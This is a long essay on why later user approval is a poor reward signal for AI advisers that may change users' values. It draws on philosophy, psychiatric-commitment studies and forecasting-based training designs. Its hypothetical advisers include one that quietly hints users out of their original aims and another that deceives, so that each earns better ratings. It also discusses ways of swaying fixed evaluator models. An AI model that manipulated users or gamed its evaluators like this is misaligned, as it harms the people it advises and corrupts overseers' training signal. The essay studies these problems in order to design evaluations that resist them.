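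Parenthood is Paul's main example. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom, she says that babysitting or having nieces doesn't prepare people for it, because parents are transformed by forming an attachment to their own child. That attachment changes their preferences and depends partly on what the child is like. If she is right, a parent can't find out what it is like to love this child before deciding whether to start caring about the child more than about sleep, so nobody could know this outcome fully and still judge it by the preferences they had before.

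Several philosophers think people can know more beforehand than Paul claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krishnamurthy suggests that babysitting or raising a cat teaches part of what parenthood is like, and Kind suggests that someone with a good imagination can use babysitting to imagine the rest. Friedman says people usually have plenty of information about a new experience and lack only its exact feel. A person can prefer not to be mauled by a shark without knowing how it feels. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

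These objections matter for ratings because an evaluator doesn't need perfect knowledge of an outcome. Someone without children can learn how much sleep new parents lose, what a child costs and how many parents are glad they had one. But parents who say they are glad are judging by a standard they acquired by becoming parents. If 95% of them are glad, that shows how parents feel, and an outsider who simply adopts their verdict also adopts their standard.

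A randomised experiment can't fully solve this problem. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that a treatment can change people so radically that the treated and untreated groups no longer match, and that comparing their results doesn't reveal the mismatch. With the four groups, researchers could measure how differently the altering adviser's users rate its advice, but they couldn't determine why from that figure alone. The adviser might have talked its users into loving study, or the users might have discovered something about it that the other raters can't yet appreciate.

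### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information accounts of well-being hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if they were fully informed. They appeal to a judge who knows everything relevant and yet speaks for the original person. These accounts respond to the fact that people often want things that would do them no good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, the informed self considers what it would want the actual, uninformed self to want, rather than choosing for itself.

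This looks like a way to obtain the rating that no changed client can give, made with the outcome known and the original standard in place. The difficulty is how much the process of informing someone might change them. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how the corrections escalate:

- Cathy would love a cat but wrongly believes she is allergic. She needs a true belief in place of a false one.
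- Dave is lonely, and it has never crossed his mind that a cat would be good company. He needs a fact he doesn't have.
- A man believes his friends when they say that opera would enrich his life, but has no wish to go. He needs to hear some, and perhaps some musical training first.
- A shy person would find stand-up comedy immensely rewarding, but only after overcoming the shyness. This person needs a different character.

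The list starts with correcting a mistake about allergies and ends with giving the person a new personality. Yet it is hard to accept one correction and refuse the next, because in each case the person is missing something good.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that there is no natural place to stop. As Noggle presents her argument, the informed self would have to see every option from the point of view of every person one might become. Noggle imagines himself as a Jesuit monk and as a neo-Nazi, each of whom would experience the same options differently. A being that had taken in all these points of view would keep little of Noggle's own commitments, so he could reasonably ask why its preferences should determine what is good for him.

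Sobel questions whether the informed self could compare lives at all. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines the argument. If the informed self hasn't lived the lives it compares, it lacks whatever can be learned only by living them. If it lives them one after another and remembers each, its memories of the earlier ones distort the later ones. If it remembers living in nine cities, for example, it can't know what life is like for a villager who has never seen one. It could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But then it matters whose standpoint it returns to, because a woman informed at 20 may rank the lives differently than she would if informed at 50.

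Gwern replies that the argument requires an infallible judge, which no method of moral judgement could provide. A commenter on the outline adds that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, much as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Both replies are reasonable when the informed versions mostly agree. They help less with the altering adviser, whose client rates the same year 2 by one standard and 4.5 by the other. A developer who accepted that the two verdicts were incomparable would have no rating to train on.

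Noggle has a better reply. He pictures a person's desires as a web, with a few commitments at the centre that make the person who they are, and many passing or instrumental wants at the edge. Full-information accounts can correct the wants at the edge without changing the central commitments. Dave's wish for company is central, and information about cats helps him satisfy it. Turning Noggle into a monk would replace his central commitments, so the monk's preferences don't count.

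This also answers a question from the philosopher David Enoch, which a reader quotes in a comment on Gwern's outline. Enoch asks why we should prefer informed desires if desires determine what is good for a person. By analogy, we charge a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Noggle answers that a person's peripheral desires serve their central commitments better when those desires are informed.

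On this view, an evaluator should ask how well the outcome served the central aims the client had when they asked for advice. If the client wanted higher pay to make their family secure, then advice to take a course that used up the savings and brought no pay rise was bad, however much they now enjoy studying. Noggle compares asking what is good for a given person to asking for the best move in a game, and asking what kind of person to be to asking which game to play. The altering adviser's client wanted help with the aims they already had, but came away with different ones.

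Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between centre and edge. He discusses Rosati's case of a man devoted to Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness who can't keep friends and badly wants some. Both commitments may be central. An adviser who coaxed him away from Rand would serve one part of him by removing another. The altering adviser could also claim to serve part of its client if the client had always had some love of learning. Many people have conflicts like this, and an AI that knows a user well could choose which side to encourage.

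### When to trust a later belief

Philosophers have worked out clearer rules for deferring to one's future beliefs. The best known is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Write P₀ for a person's present degrees of belief, P₁ for their later ones and A for some claim about the world. Then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

Supposing that you will later give A a probability of x, you should give it a probability of x now. Your present probability for A should therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might later give it, weighted by how likely you are to give each one.

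For example, suppose a client who is 60% sure that a course leads to a pay rise is about to talk to a graduate. The client expects to come away either 90% or 30% sure, with equal chances. The average is 60%, which matches their current confidence, as the principle requires. Now suppose the client knows that a certain adviser will leave them 90% sure whatever the facts are. By the principle, they should already be 90% sure. If that seems absurd, it is because the client doesn't regard what the adviser does as evidence.

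The principle therefore needs a restriction. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, discusses David Christensen's example of someone who has taken a large dose of a drug. Even if they will be 99% sure in an hour that they can fly, it is very unlikely that they will be able to. The principle also fails for people who expect to be tired, brainwashed or forgetful.

Spohn proposes trusting whichever state of belief is superior, earlier or later. Suppose you know today that you have a dental appointment on Tuesday, but tomorrow you will be muddled and think it is on Wednesday. Today you should keep believing it is on Tuesday, and tomorrow you should defer to today's belief if you can find out what it was. You are justified in deferring to your later self when you regard the change as an improvement, such as gaining evidence. Spohn leaves it to you to judge whether a change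 is an improvement, though others can argue with your judgment.

The altering adviser's client both learned the outcome and came under the adviser's influence. Spohn considers a similar mixed change in beliefs, where someone first forgets some things and then learns others. They have to work out what they would have believed if they had learned the new things without forgetting the old, rather than just trust their final beliefs or return to their original ones. The client's equivalent is the missing rating of 2. Spohn has no general method for working this out, and says that doing so would require quite different theoretical tools.

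R. A. Briggs proposed a correction in 2009, which Spohn cites. The present belief should be

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − D

where D is the expected distortion, meaning how far the later belief is likely to depart from what true evidence would support. A man who knows that he is typically ten points too confident when tired can subtract ten points. If we borrow the formula for ratings, the client's 4.5 minus an alteration effect of 2.5 gives 2. But the tired man can learn his D from many earlier evenings. The client changes once, and to calculate D for that change we would already need to know the undistorted rating.

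### From beliefs to standards

Spohn's rule assumes that a change of belief is always for the better or for the worse. In his example, he is firmly convinced today that he will be healthy next year, then wakes up tomorrow equally convinced of the opposite without having learned anything. He couldn't be neutral about that change, because beliefs are judged by a single standard, truth. He accepts that changes in the kind of person one is are different. People often have no settled preference about them, and a jazz lover might not mind hearing that in ten years they will prefer folk. Noggle makes the related point that truth is the same for everyone, but what makes one person well off may not suit another.

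Predictability also means something different for standards. If you are certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince you of something, you should believe it today. Expectant parents may be certain that they will soon put their child before their career, but they aren't making a mistake if they don't feel that way yet. So a standard can change in a predictable direction without anything having gone wrong. A source that always pushes beliefs the same way gives itself away, and a source that always pushes standards the same way may be an adviser or a baby. (The uninfluenceable learning that Armstrong and colleagues describe avoids the difficulty by assuming that facts about the environment settle the right standard.)

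Leaving the assessment to the person causes a further problem, because Spohn assumes that the person's view of which state is superior stays the same throughout, and the altering adviser changes that view as well. Before the course, the client would see the loss of interest in money as a decline and would discount the later rating. Afterwards, the client sees it as growth and discounts the earlier one. The client follows Spohn's rule in both cases. Figures could settle a disagreement between the earlier and later client about whether graduates get pay rises, but not one about whether they ought to care about pay.

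The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian who foresaw such a disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man was a socialist who stood to inherit a fortune that might make him abandon his ideals. He told his wife that if he lost them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The older, richer man might well reply that he had learned how the world works.

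Some philosophers would side with the later judge. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life's value to you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, not on how you would have felt had you never led it. If so, the client's old standard has no bearing on how good the new life is for them. The forum post about the pill takes the opposite view, that a person who wants to honour their present attachments could be worse off for swallowing it, however happy it made them.

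The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise suggested by Richard Pettigrew, who would use a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the original standard has weight w and the altered one has weight 1 − w, the altering adviser scores 2w + 4.5(1 − w). The candid adviser scores 3.5 whatever the weight, since its client's standard never changed. The altering adviser wins if w is below 0.4. The formula shows that the two sides disagree about w, but somebody still has to choose it. Paul also objects that this approach treats a person's future selves like other people.

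### Tests for learning and alteration

The earlier rough test was to tell the same facts to an outsider who has the evaluator's original aims. If the outsider's rating doesn't rise too, that suggests the evaluator has been altered. This conclusion is safe only if people can pass the facts on to others. A description of an opera may not move an outsider, even if the new opera lover has discovered something real.

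We can instead ask whether the original self would accept the cause of the change as relevant. A man who refuses knee exercises because he thinks they are harmful would agree that evidence of their safety matters. Someone facing the attachment pill would not regard its chemistry as a reason to love different people. The altering adviser's client might accept the pleasure of studying as relevant, but not the repeated hints that wanting money is shallow. The test is inconclusive when people can't see why something matters until they have changed, which is common with music. It can also give the wrong result if the original self is prejudiced and refuses to consider facts that ought to count.

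Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a test for some of these cases, which is whether the person set out to acquire the new standard. Someone who takes up wine tasting, for example, doesn't yet know what there is to appreciate but wants to become a person who appreciates it. A client who asked for help becoming more studious passes this test, while the altering adviser's client does not. But the test doesn't settle the case of the man in therapy, who went looking for relief and found different priorities. An adviser could also easily get around it by first persuading the client to want the change.

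Another test, based on the reflection principle, is whether the new standard would have come about whatever the facts were. If clients come to love studying on well-taught courses but not on dull ones, they are probably learning something from the experience. If the altering adviser's clients end up loving every course it recommends, the adviser is more likely the cause. Researchers could check this by having the same adviser recommend courses of very different quality. The test can't settle the case of parenthood, since most parents come to love their children whatever the children are like, and few people would call that a delusion.

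In the case of the man in therapy, it would help to know how the therapist's other patients changed. If some of them found that they wanted to work more, the therapist was probably helping people find out what suited them. If every patient left working forty hours a week and thinking poorly of ambition, the man's contentment would be better evidence of the therapist's influence than of what suited him.

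## Does later approval justify what was done to the person?

If the man in therapy is glad he went and has no false beliefs about what happened there, his gladness is some evidence that the therapy was good for him. But people who know all the facts can reasonably be glad about choices that made things worse or that nobody had the right to make for them.

### When being glad is a reason

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a seemingly sensible kind of reasoning that nearly everyone uses. One evening she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she concludes that she should work.

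Then she imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that motherhood now would make it much harder to get an education, but also that once she has a child she will love him and won't wish she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now because she'll be glad she did. Most people think she should wait, yet her argument has the same form as the one about the paper.

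Harman sets aside cases where the gladness is clearly defective. Someone might take a drug that makes them delighted with ruinous choices, or go on an expedition that turns up misleading evidence of a great discovery. The young mother's gladness involves no such mistake. To find what has gone wrong, Harman writes out the argument with its missing step:

1. I will later prefer to have made this choice, and that preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
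2. If I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse at judging, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects the second step, which applies the reflection principle to desires instead of beliefs. She accepts the first step, though a critic might say that love has warped the mother's judgement and that anyone who knows waiting would have been better should wish they had waited. Harman thinks the mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer a world with her child in it. The mother's love for him makes the preference reasonable, but before she conceives there is no child for her to love. Unlike beliefs, which always aim at the truth, preferences can reasonably change as our characters change and we come to love different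 people.

Harman's most disputed example is about parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. They expect to love the deaf adult he would become without it, and he would probably be glad to be who he is. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because she believes deafness closes off more than it offers. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't accept that it is worse to be deaf, but she agrees that the expected love and gladness don't justify declining the implant, because parents who chose it could defend their choice in the same way.

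The case closest to the altering adviser is about someone who is happy to be lazy and to challenge authority, and who considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Service would make them tough and respectful, and would also make them value those traits. Harman thinks it is bad reasoning to join because they would later approve of having joined, though she admits that the mistake is less obvious in this case. Philip Pettit objected that her counterexamples all depend on love for a particular person. She replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe it in the remaining cases. Her reply removes one argument for joining, but it doesn't show that the recruit would be wrong to join.

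Harman still thinks the reasoning is usually good. In the case of the paper, she should work because working is the better choice, and she will be glad she did for the same reason. Her future gladness is therefore a sign that the choice is right, but it doesn't make the choice right. It stops being a good sign if she can see that it would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, love and attachment, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. The altering adviser's client now thinks wanting money is shallow, so they may well be unable to identify with a version of themselves who still wants it.

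Harman relies on a connection between being glad and having chosen well, but training can weaken it. Once a developer rewards an AI for making users glad, approval that used to be a fair guide to good advice may become a poor one.

### The futures that didn't happen

If the girl waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited, so the reasoning supports both choices. Harman thinks they aren't both reasonable, because having a baby at fourteen would still make the girl's life much worse.

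Another idea is to choose the future in which the person would be gladder. Harman objects with the case of Mary, who has four children and can only just make ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child anyway, she will be intensely glad she did, because she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent. Choosing the future in which she is gladder would therefore mean having the fifth child. Training on late ratings makes the same kind of comparison when it favours the altering adviser's 4.5 over the candid adviser's 3.5.

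Howard argues that future attitudes should count only when we consider those from all the relevant possible futures. She focuses on decisions that people make for others, especially their children. She cites a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from a French circus family, who said on television that his father had broken his legs as a child to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Even if the father could have predicted his son's gratitude, he obviously shouldn't have broken the boy's legs.

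According to Howard, the father goes wrong by considering only the future in which he has broken his son's legs. He ignores the future in which his son's legs are intact and the son has many more careers to choose from. She also suspects that the clown's approval is what the philosopher Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference, which people form without realising it because their options have shrunk. The clown may give the same answer whether he loves clowning for its own sake or has made the best of the only career left to him. We can see this problem without deciding whether clowning is a good life.

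Howard thinks the comparison is necessary even when nobody's character is at stake. If the alternative to working on the paper is an evening with an old friend, Harman would be glad whichever she did, so her gladness about either can't show that it was the better choice. Howard concludes that expected gladness isn't even a provisional reason on its own, and that anyone who relies on it should show what else it is evidence of.

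She seems right about choosing between options. A high rating given later shows that the person found the future they got acceptable, but not that they would have found the alternatives worse. Comparing the futures doesn't always settle the choice, though, since the person may approve of whichever one they end up in.

### Better off as judged by themselves

Governments face this difficulty when they try to influence people's choices for their own good. A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, without removing any of them, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it in an imaginary interview afterwards, given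 all the evidence, plenty of time and no biases.

In Pettigrew's example, a man would rather not have children, and the government nudges him into adopting one. He forms a strong bond with the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test of later approval. Yet the government pushed him towards something he didn't want, knowing he would come to want it.

Sunstein (2017) had already recognised part of the problem, acknowledging in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the criterion is ambiguous. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a passage saying that people whose preferences are a product of the nudge may end up "happy and possibly grateful" even if they didn't want to be nudged.

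Paul and Sunstein (2025) explain in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion is attractive because it gives authority to the people affected, who may be best placed to know whether a choice has made their lives better. But when a choice would transform someone, they might be happy with the result either way, so their judgement doesn't identify one option as best. For example, if someone would be just as content with a child as without one, their later judgement gives an official no reason to nudge them in either direction.

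Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might settle such cases, although it is hard to compare goods as different as freedom and family life. The criterion would also lose some of its appeal, because someone other than the chooser would have to decide what counts as welfare.

We could also ask people both before and after, and accept a nudge only if they would approve both times. Pettigrew considers this requirement and rejects it. It would block the nudge to adopt and stop an AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But the earlier self could also veto any change, even one that cured a delusion.

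### Converted against their will

Rawls argues that a person's later acceptance of a change does not make it permissible to impose it (*A Theory of Justice*, revised edition, 1999, section 39, p. 219). He imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Others subject them, against their wishes, to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view. In time, both sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls concludes, "We are still not permitted to submit them to this treatment."

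If the swapped beliefs contradict each other, at most one person can have moved from error to truth. Both still approve of the change, so their approval is no evidence that either has learned anything.

Rawls says that when we decide for people who can't decide for themselves, we must be able to argue that they would accept our decision once their reason had developed or recovered. He adds two conditions. The person's reason or will must evidently have failed or be absent. The decision must also respect justice and the person's more permanent aims. If we don't know those aims, we must instead seek things that people want whatever else they want. Without these limits, Rawls warns, people could attack someone's convictions and character by any means that offered "the prospect of securing consent later on".

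*Constructive Alignment* sets the condition that people, judging by their final preferences, shouldn't reject the course of events. This resembles Rawls's requirement of later acceptance, but without the limits he added. The altering adviser meets the condition but violates both limits, since its client was of sound mind and had a settled wish for higher pay. However, the client asked for advice and was free to ignore it, while Rawls's converts had no choice, so his example counts more clearly against hidden pressure than against open argument.

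Howard thinks Rawls moves too quickly. She retells the example with a psychiatrist who gives one patient shock therapy. If the psychiatrist can explain the patient's later approval only by saying "because I treated her", that approval does not justify the treatment. But the treatment might instead have led the patient to develop, over time, values she can defend with her own reasons. Howard points out that all our values have causes, and that parents constantly influence their children's values without asking permission.

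Rawls has a partial answer. Children are his first example of people who can't yet manage their own affairs, and he says that education must respect the same limits, so his view allows for piano lessons. He and Howard still disagree about adults of sound mind, where examples from parenting help Howard less. She also chose those examples partly to set aside whether the person deciding has the authority to decide. Parents usually have that authority, but nobody gave the altering adviser authority over what its client should care about.

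### The "thank you" theory

Psychiatrists have relied on later approval to justify treating people in hospital against their will. In 1975 Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, proposed what he called the "thank you" theory of civil commitment in his book *Mental Health and Law*. In a review with the same title, Peele (1976) interprets the theory as a test of whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the people who locked them up and treated them.

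Stone suggested a different test, which Robitscher (1978) quotes in another review of *Mental Health and Law*. The test is whether "a reasonable man", given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment that has had a known range of results in similar cases. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient wasn't competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution.

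A hospital that made its patients grateful without making them better could pass Peele's version of the test but not Stone's. Stone's reasonable person never undergoes the treatment, so it can't change their judgment, and they judge by how similar patients fared rather than how pleased those patients were.

Researchers have mostly studied what patients say afterwards. In *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, Beck and Golowka (1988) interviewed 104 patients in a state hospital and interviewed 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of those 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being there. At discharge, 15 of these doubters, about four in ten, thought it had helped. That share may be too high, because patients who did well were more likely to get a second interview.

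In a larger study, *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. Of these, 140 were involuntary admissions. The researchers reinterviewed 62% of the patients about a month after discharge, when nobody could legally compel them to accept treatment. The table shows how many had changed their minds about whether they had needed hospitalization.

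| View at admission | Patients | Changed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Needed hospital | 198 | 9 (5%) |
| Did not need hospital | 64 | 33 (52%) |
| Did not need hospital, and felt coerced | 45 | 20 (44%) |
| Did not need hospital, but did not feel coerced | 18 | 13 (72%) |

Among involuntary patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 61% still said so later. But the overall share of patients who thought they had needed hospital rose from 76% to 85%, and a hospital that looked only at the 85% might conclude that its patients approved of what it had done.

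On average, patients reported as much coercion and pressure in their admission to hospital as before, and they felt no better about it. Gardner and colleagues found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even when they now agreed that they had needed treatment, and suggest that the name "thank you" theory may be misleading.

Patients' answers about coercion stayed steady, which also helps to explain why they changed their minds about needing hospital. If they had simply been in a better mood, or had judged everything the hospital did more generously, those answers should have improved too. But the study can't show whether patients had learned how ill they had been or had come to share the hospital's view of them. Some may also have had doubts at admission that they were unwilling to voice while others were pressing them to go in. Patients who had accepted from the start that they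 had a mental illness were more likely to change their minds about hospital. Some of them may have needed only to learn how serious it was.

### Approving of the result and approving of the method

A patient can agree that she needed treatment and still think her family shouldn't have threatened her to get her into hospital. Gardner and colleagues cite the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argues that later approval doesn't cancel an earlier refusal. If a reasonable number of patients later approve, that may show doctors were right not to give such refusals too much weight. The patients who refused were still coerced, and may go on resenting it.

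Howard similarly distinguishes accepting a decision from endorsing it. A parent takes a child's modest college fund to the slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be very happy with the money and still think the gamble was wrong. Pettigrew makes the same kind of distinction for nudges. Someone who wants to make their own choices, mistakes included, may be glad they saved for retirement but not glad the government steered them into it.

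A single rating can't express these mixed judgements. The altering adviser's client gives the advice 4.5, but we don't know whether they approve of how the adviser changed their mind about money. A developer could ask about that separately, and the hospital study suggests this might work, because patients' views of coercion stayed the same while their views of the result changed. But those patients had noticed the coercion when it happened. A client who never noticed the adviser's hints can't object to them, and an AI that can change how people feel about money may also change how they feel about persuasion.

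### The case for the later self

We should still listen to people after they have changed. A child who hates piano practice is a poor judge of how much being able to play will be worth. Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard quotes, describes parents' decisions as a wager that their children will eventually see the wisdom of them. He calls this "future-oriented consent". Howard adds that it makes parents consider what the child will care about, not only what they think is good for the child. This is especially helpful when reasonable people disagree about what is best, as they do about homeschooling.

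For people who have recovered from an illness, the earlier standard may be the distorted one. If depression convinced someone that they didn't deserve help, always deferring to that view would mean judging their treatment by a belief the illness caused. In Beck and Golowka's study, patients who came to see hospital as helpful were more likely to have improved in the opinion of others, which gives the later judgement some outside support.

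Moral growth is harder to fit into a scheme that always favours the original standard. Suppose a father asks an AI how to talk his daughter out of going to university. The AI argues openly that he should let her go, and he gradually changes his mind. A year later he is proud of her and grateful for the advice. The advice failed by the standard he had when he asked, and a developer who trained on that standard would teach the AI to help the next father keep his daughter at home. Noggle could reply that the father always mainly wanted his daughter to do well. That may be true of this father, but some parents do care more about obedience.

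Anyone who accepts some changed judges and not others also needs a principle for choosing between them. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, allows some interference that people later endorse, but *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) argues that his limits on which endorsements count are arbitrary. A developer who trusted the grateful father but not the altering adviser's client, simply because the developer preferred the father's new values, would be open to the same criticism.

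A better reason to treat them differently is how each changed. The father heard an argument that he could have rejected, and he could repeat it to someone who had never used the AI. The adviser's client absorbed a series of hints that wanting money is shallow. The client's new standard is suspect because the adviser produced both the standard and the advice the client now uses it to praise. Having a cause doesn't by itself make the new standard suspect, since something caused the old one too.

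This suspicion applies less to complaints. The involuntary patients who still said they hadn't needed hospital had been through everything the hospital could do to persuade them, and some of them may have been right. If the altering adviser's client had come to love studying and still thought the advice was bad, that would be a serious criticism. Regret can be mistaken, though. Harman leaves open whether an experience could give someone a reasonable aversion to a choice that was best, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a choice that wasn't.

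## Which designs let an unaltered judge see the outcome?

If the altering adviser's client can no longer judge the advice independently, the developer can look for another judge who knows that the pay rise never came and cares about pay as much as the client did at the start. In the three-adviser example, such a judge gives the candid adviser 3.5 and each of the other two 2.

The table compares six designs meant to produce this verdict or something close to it. They differ most in how much the judge learns about the outcome.

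| Design | What the judge knows about the outcome | Adviser it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes, fixed evaluator model | A simulation of it | Candid, if the evaluator applies the client's original aims |
| Unexposed evaluator | What really happened | Candid, on the same condition |
| Criteria written beforehand | What really happened, where the criteria cover it | Candid |
| Outcomes settled by external facts | Whether a forecast came true | Whoever forecasts best, here the candid adviser |
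| Frozen reward model | Nothing, unless the developer supplies it | Deceptive if it scores conversations, candid if it scores outcomes |
| Decoupled approval | Only what the judge can foresee | Candid if the judge foresees well, otherwise deceptive |

### Simulated outcomes and a fixed evaluator

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes partly because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice raises practical and ethical problems. For career advice, as in their simulated shop, one model would play the client, a world model would simulate the results of the client's decisions, and an evaluator model would read the conversations and outcomes and pick the better of two advisers. The developer would train the adviser on these choices and leave the evaluator unchanged.

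An evaluator with the client's original aims would see that the client's pay hadn't risen and would prefer the candid adviser. But even if the evaluator's parameters are fixed, its answer still depends on the conversation it reads. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment was also fixed, and the prosecutors still learned to sway it. An evaluator that has just read that wanting money is shallow may give less weight to a missing pay rise. Because the same evaluator judges every conversation, training can also find the wording that sways it most.

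It may help if the developer restates the client's aims just before the rating. Showing the evaluator only the outcome would block persuasion completely, but an adviser who lied and got lucky would look as good as an honest one.

The simulator may also leave out changes in the client. Liang and colleagues keep the user's preferences fixed in their model. Fixed preferences suit the evaluator, whose standard should not change, but they can make the simulation wrong. For example, a real client who has come to love studying may borrow money for a second course, while a simulated client with the original aims goes back to work. The evaluator then sees a higher bank balance than the real client would have.

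A better simulator would therefore let the client change, which creates a new risk. If the developer saves a step by asking the simulated client for the rating, an accurate simulation of the altering adviser's client will give a 4.5.

### An evaluator who never met the AI

An evaluator who has never used the AI adviser can judge the real outcomes of its advice. The client writes down their aims before the first consultation. A year later, the developer gives the evaluator those aims, the conversation, and the facts about what happened. The evaluator rates how well the advice served the client's aims, and the developer trains the adviser on that rating. Stone's test for psychiatric commitment relies on a similar judge.

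A version of this judge already exists for a narrower job. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model to forecast events and use a second model, the resolver, to decide what happened. The resolver reads later news but never sees the forecasts, and the training doesn't change it. So the forecaster can't cause the resolver's mistakes, though they still add noise to the training signal.

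Someone rating advice needs to see the advice, so an adviser can still try to influence them. But changing a stranger's values with one transcript is probably harder than changing a client's over a year, and the developer can use a different stranger for each transcript. The developer can also cut passages that don't bear on the decision, though someone has to decide which passages those are.

Outsiders may also misjudge what the client wanted. Random mistakes will largely average out over many ratings, but shared ones won't. Suppose the outsiders tend to think that a contented client must have had good advice. If they give the client's new standard enough weight, they will rate the altering adviser higher, as can also happen under Pettigrew's compromise.

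A developer could check whether outsiders can judge on clients' behalf by asking clients, before they meet the AI adviser, to rate a few imaginary outcomes, and then asking the outsiders to predict those ratings. Outsiders who can't predict them shouldn't judge the real outcomes. Suitable outsiders may also become harder to find, because a person who has never used this adviser may have spent years with a similar one, which may have changed them in the same direction.

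### Criteria written down beforehand

Before the first consultation, clients can also write a checklist of what the advice should achieve and by when. The developer stores it where the AI can't edit it, and on the agreed date someone compares it with the facts. If the client wrote "higher pay within a year, without leaving my job", the candid adviser passes and the other two fail, regardless of how the client now feels about money.

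The list has to come from the client, which can be hard to ensure. Carroll and colleagues mention GATE, a 2023 method in which a language model asks people what they want, as a way to record a user's initial wishes. If the interviewer is also the adviser, it can influence the list with a question such as "Would you say personal growth matters more to you than salary?" It would be safer to use a plain form or an interviewer that gains nothing from the later score.

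Vague criteria leave room for the client to change their meaning. A client who asked for "a rewarding career" in January may sincerely read the phrase differently in December. "Pay up by 5%" can't be reinterpreted this way, but it covers much less. An adviser could meet it by pushing the client into a better-paid job under an unbearable manager, because few people think to include a tolerable manager in their criteria. An unexposed evaluator could help by applying the vaguer criteria, ideally with examples from the client of what would count.

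People can also write clear criteria for the wrong goal. The man in therapy would probably have written "able to work seventy hours again".

### Outcomes settled by facts

Some outcomes take hardly any judgement to assess. Turtel and colleagues train a model on resolved forecasts by taking news articles up to some past date and generating yes-or-no questions about what happened next. The model reads only the earlier articles and gives a probability. Once a resolver has settled the answer, the training algorithm rewards the model according to how close its probability was. The events are already over, so nobody has to wait for the results.

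Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search for its own evidence. They trained it on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. To stop the model from finding the answers, they blocked betting sites, removed pages dated after the cutoff, and had another model check each remaining result for leaks. The reward is

r = 1 − (p − y)²

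where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This formula makes honesty the best policy. If an event has a true chance q, the expected reward is highest when p = q. For an event with a 60% chance, saying 60% earns 0.76 on average, while saying 90% earns 0.67.

The method makes models' stated confidence more accurate. Turtel and colleagues used it to train the open model Qwen3-32B, then tested the result on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and how often events happened, fell by about half. It also outperformed a model seven times its size.

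Afifi and colleagues cut calibration error by 31%, and their small model's squared error was 0.254, slightly lower than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. But always answering 50% would have given a lower error of 0.25, and the betting market's error was 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain. Even so, better calibration didn't mean the model could predict the outcomes well.

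Earlier work combined seven training runs and got a squared error of 0.190. That system also made a $52 profit in simulated bets, according to *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) ranks pairs of the model's own forecasts by how close they are to the result. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% beats one of 10%. This gives the developer the same kind of data as preference training without asking anyone what they prefer.

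To apply this to advice, a developer could require each adviser to state the probability of each outcome it promises. Suppose the candid adviser gives a 90% chance of a modest rise, and the rise happens. The deceptive adviser gives a 95% chance of a promotion and the altering adviser gives an 80% chance of a large rise, but neither happens. The candid adviser's reward is 0.99, the deceptive adviser's is 0.10 and the altering adviser's is 0.36.

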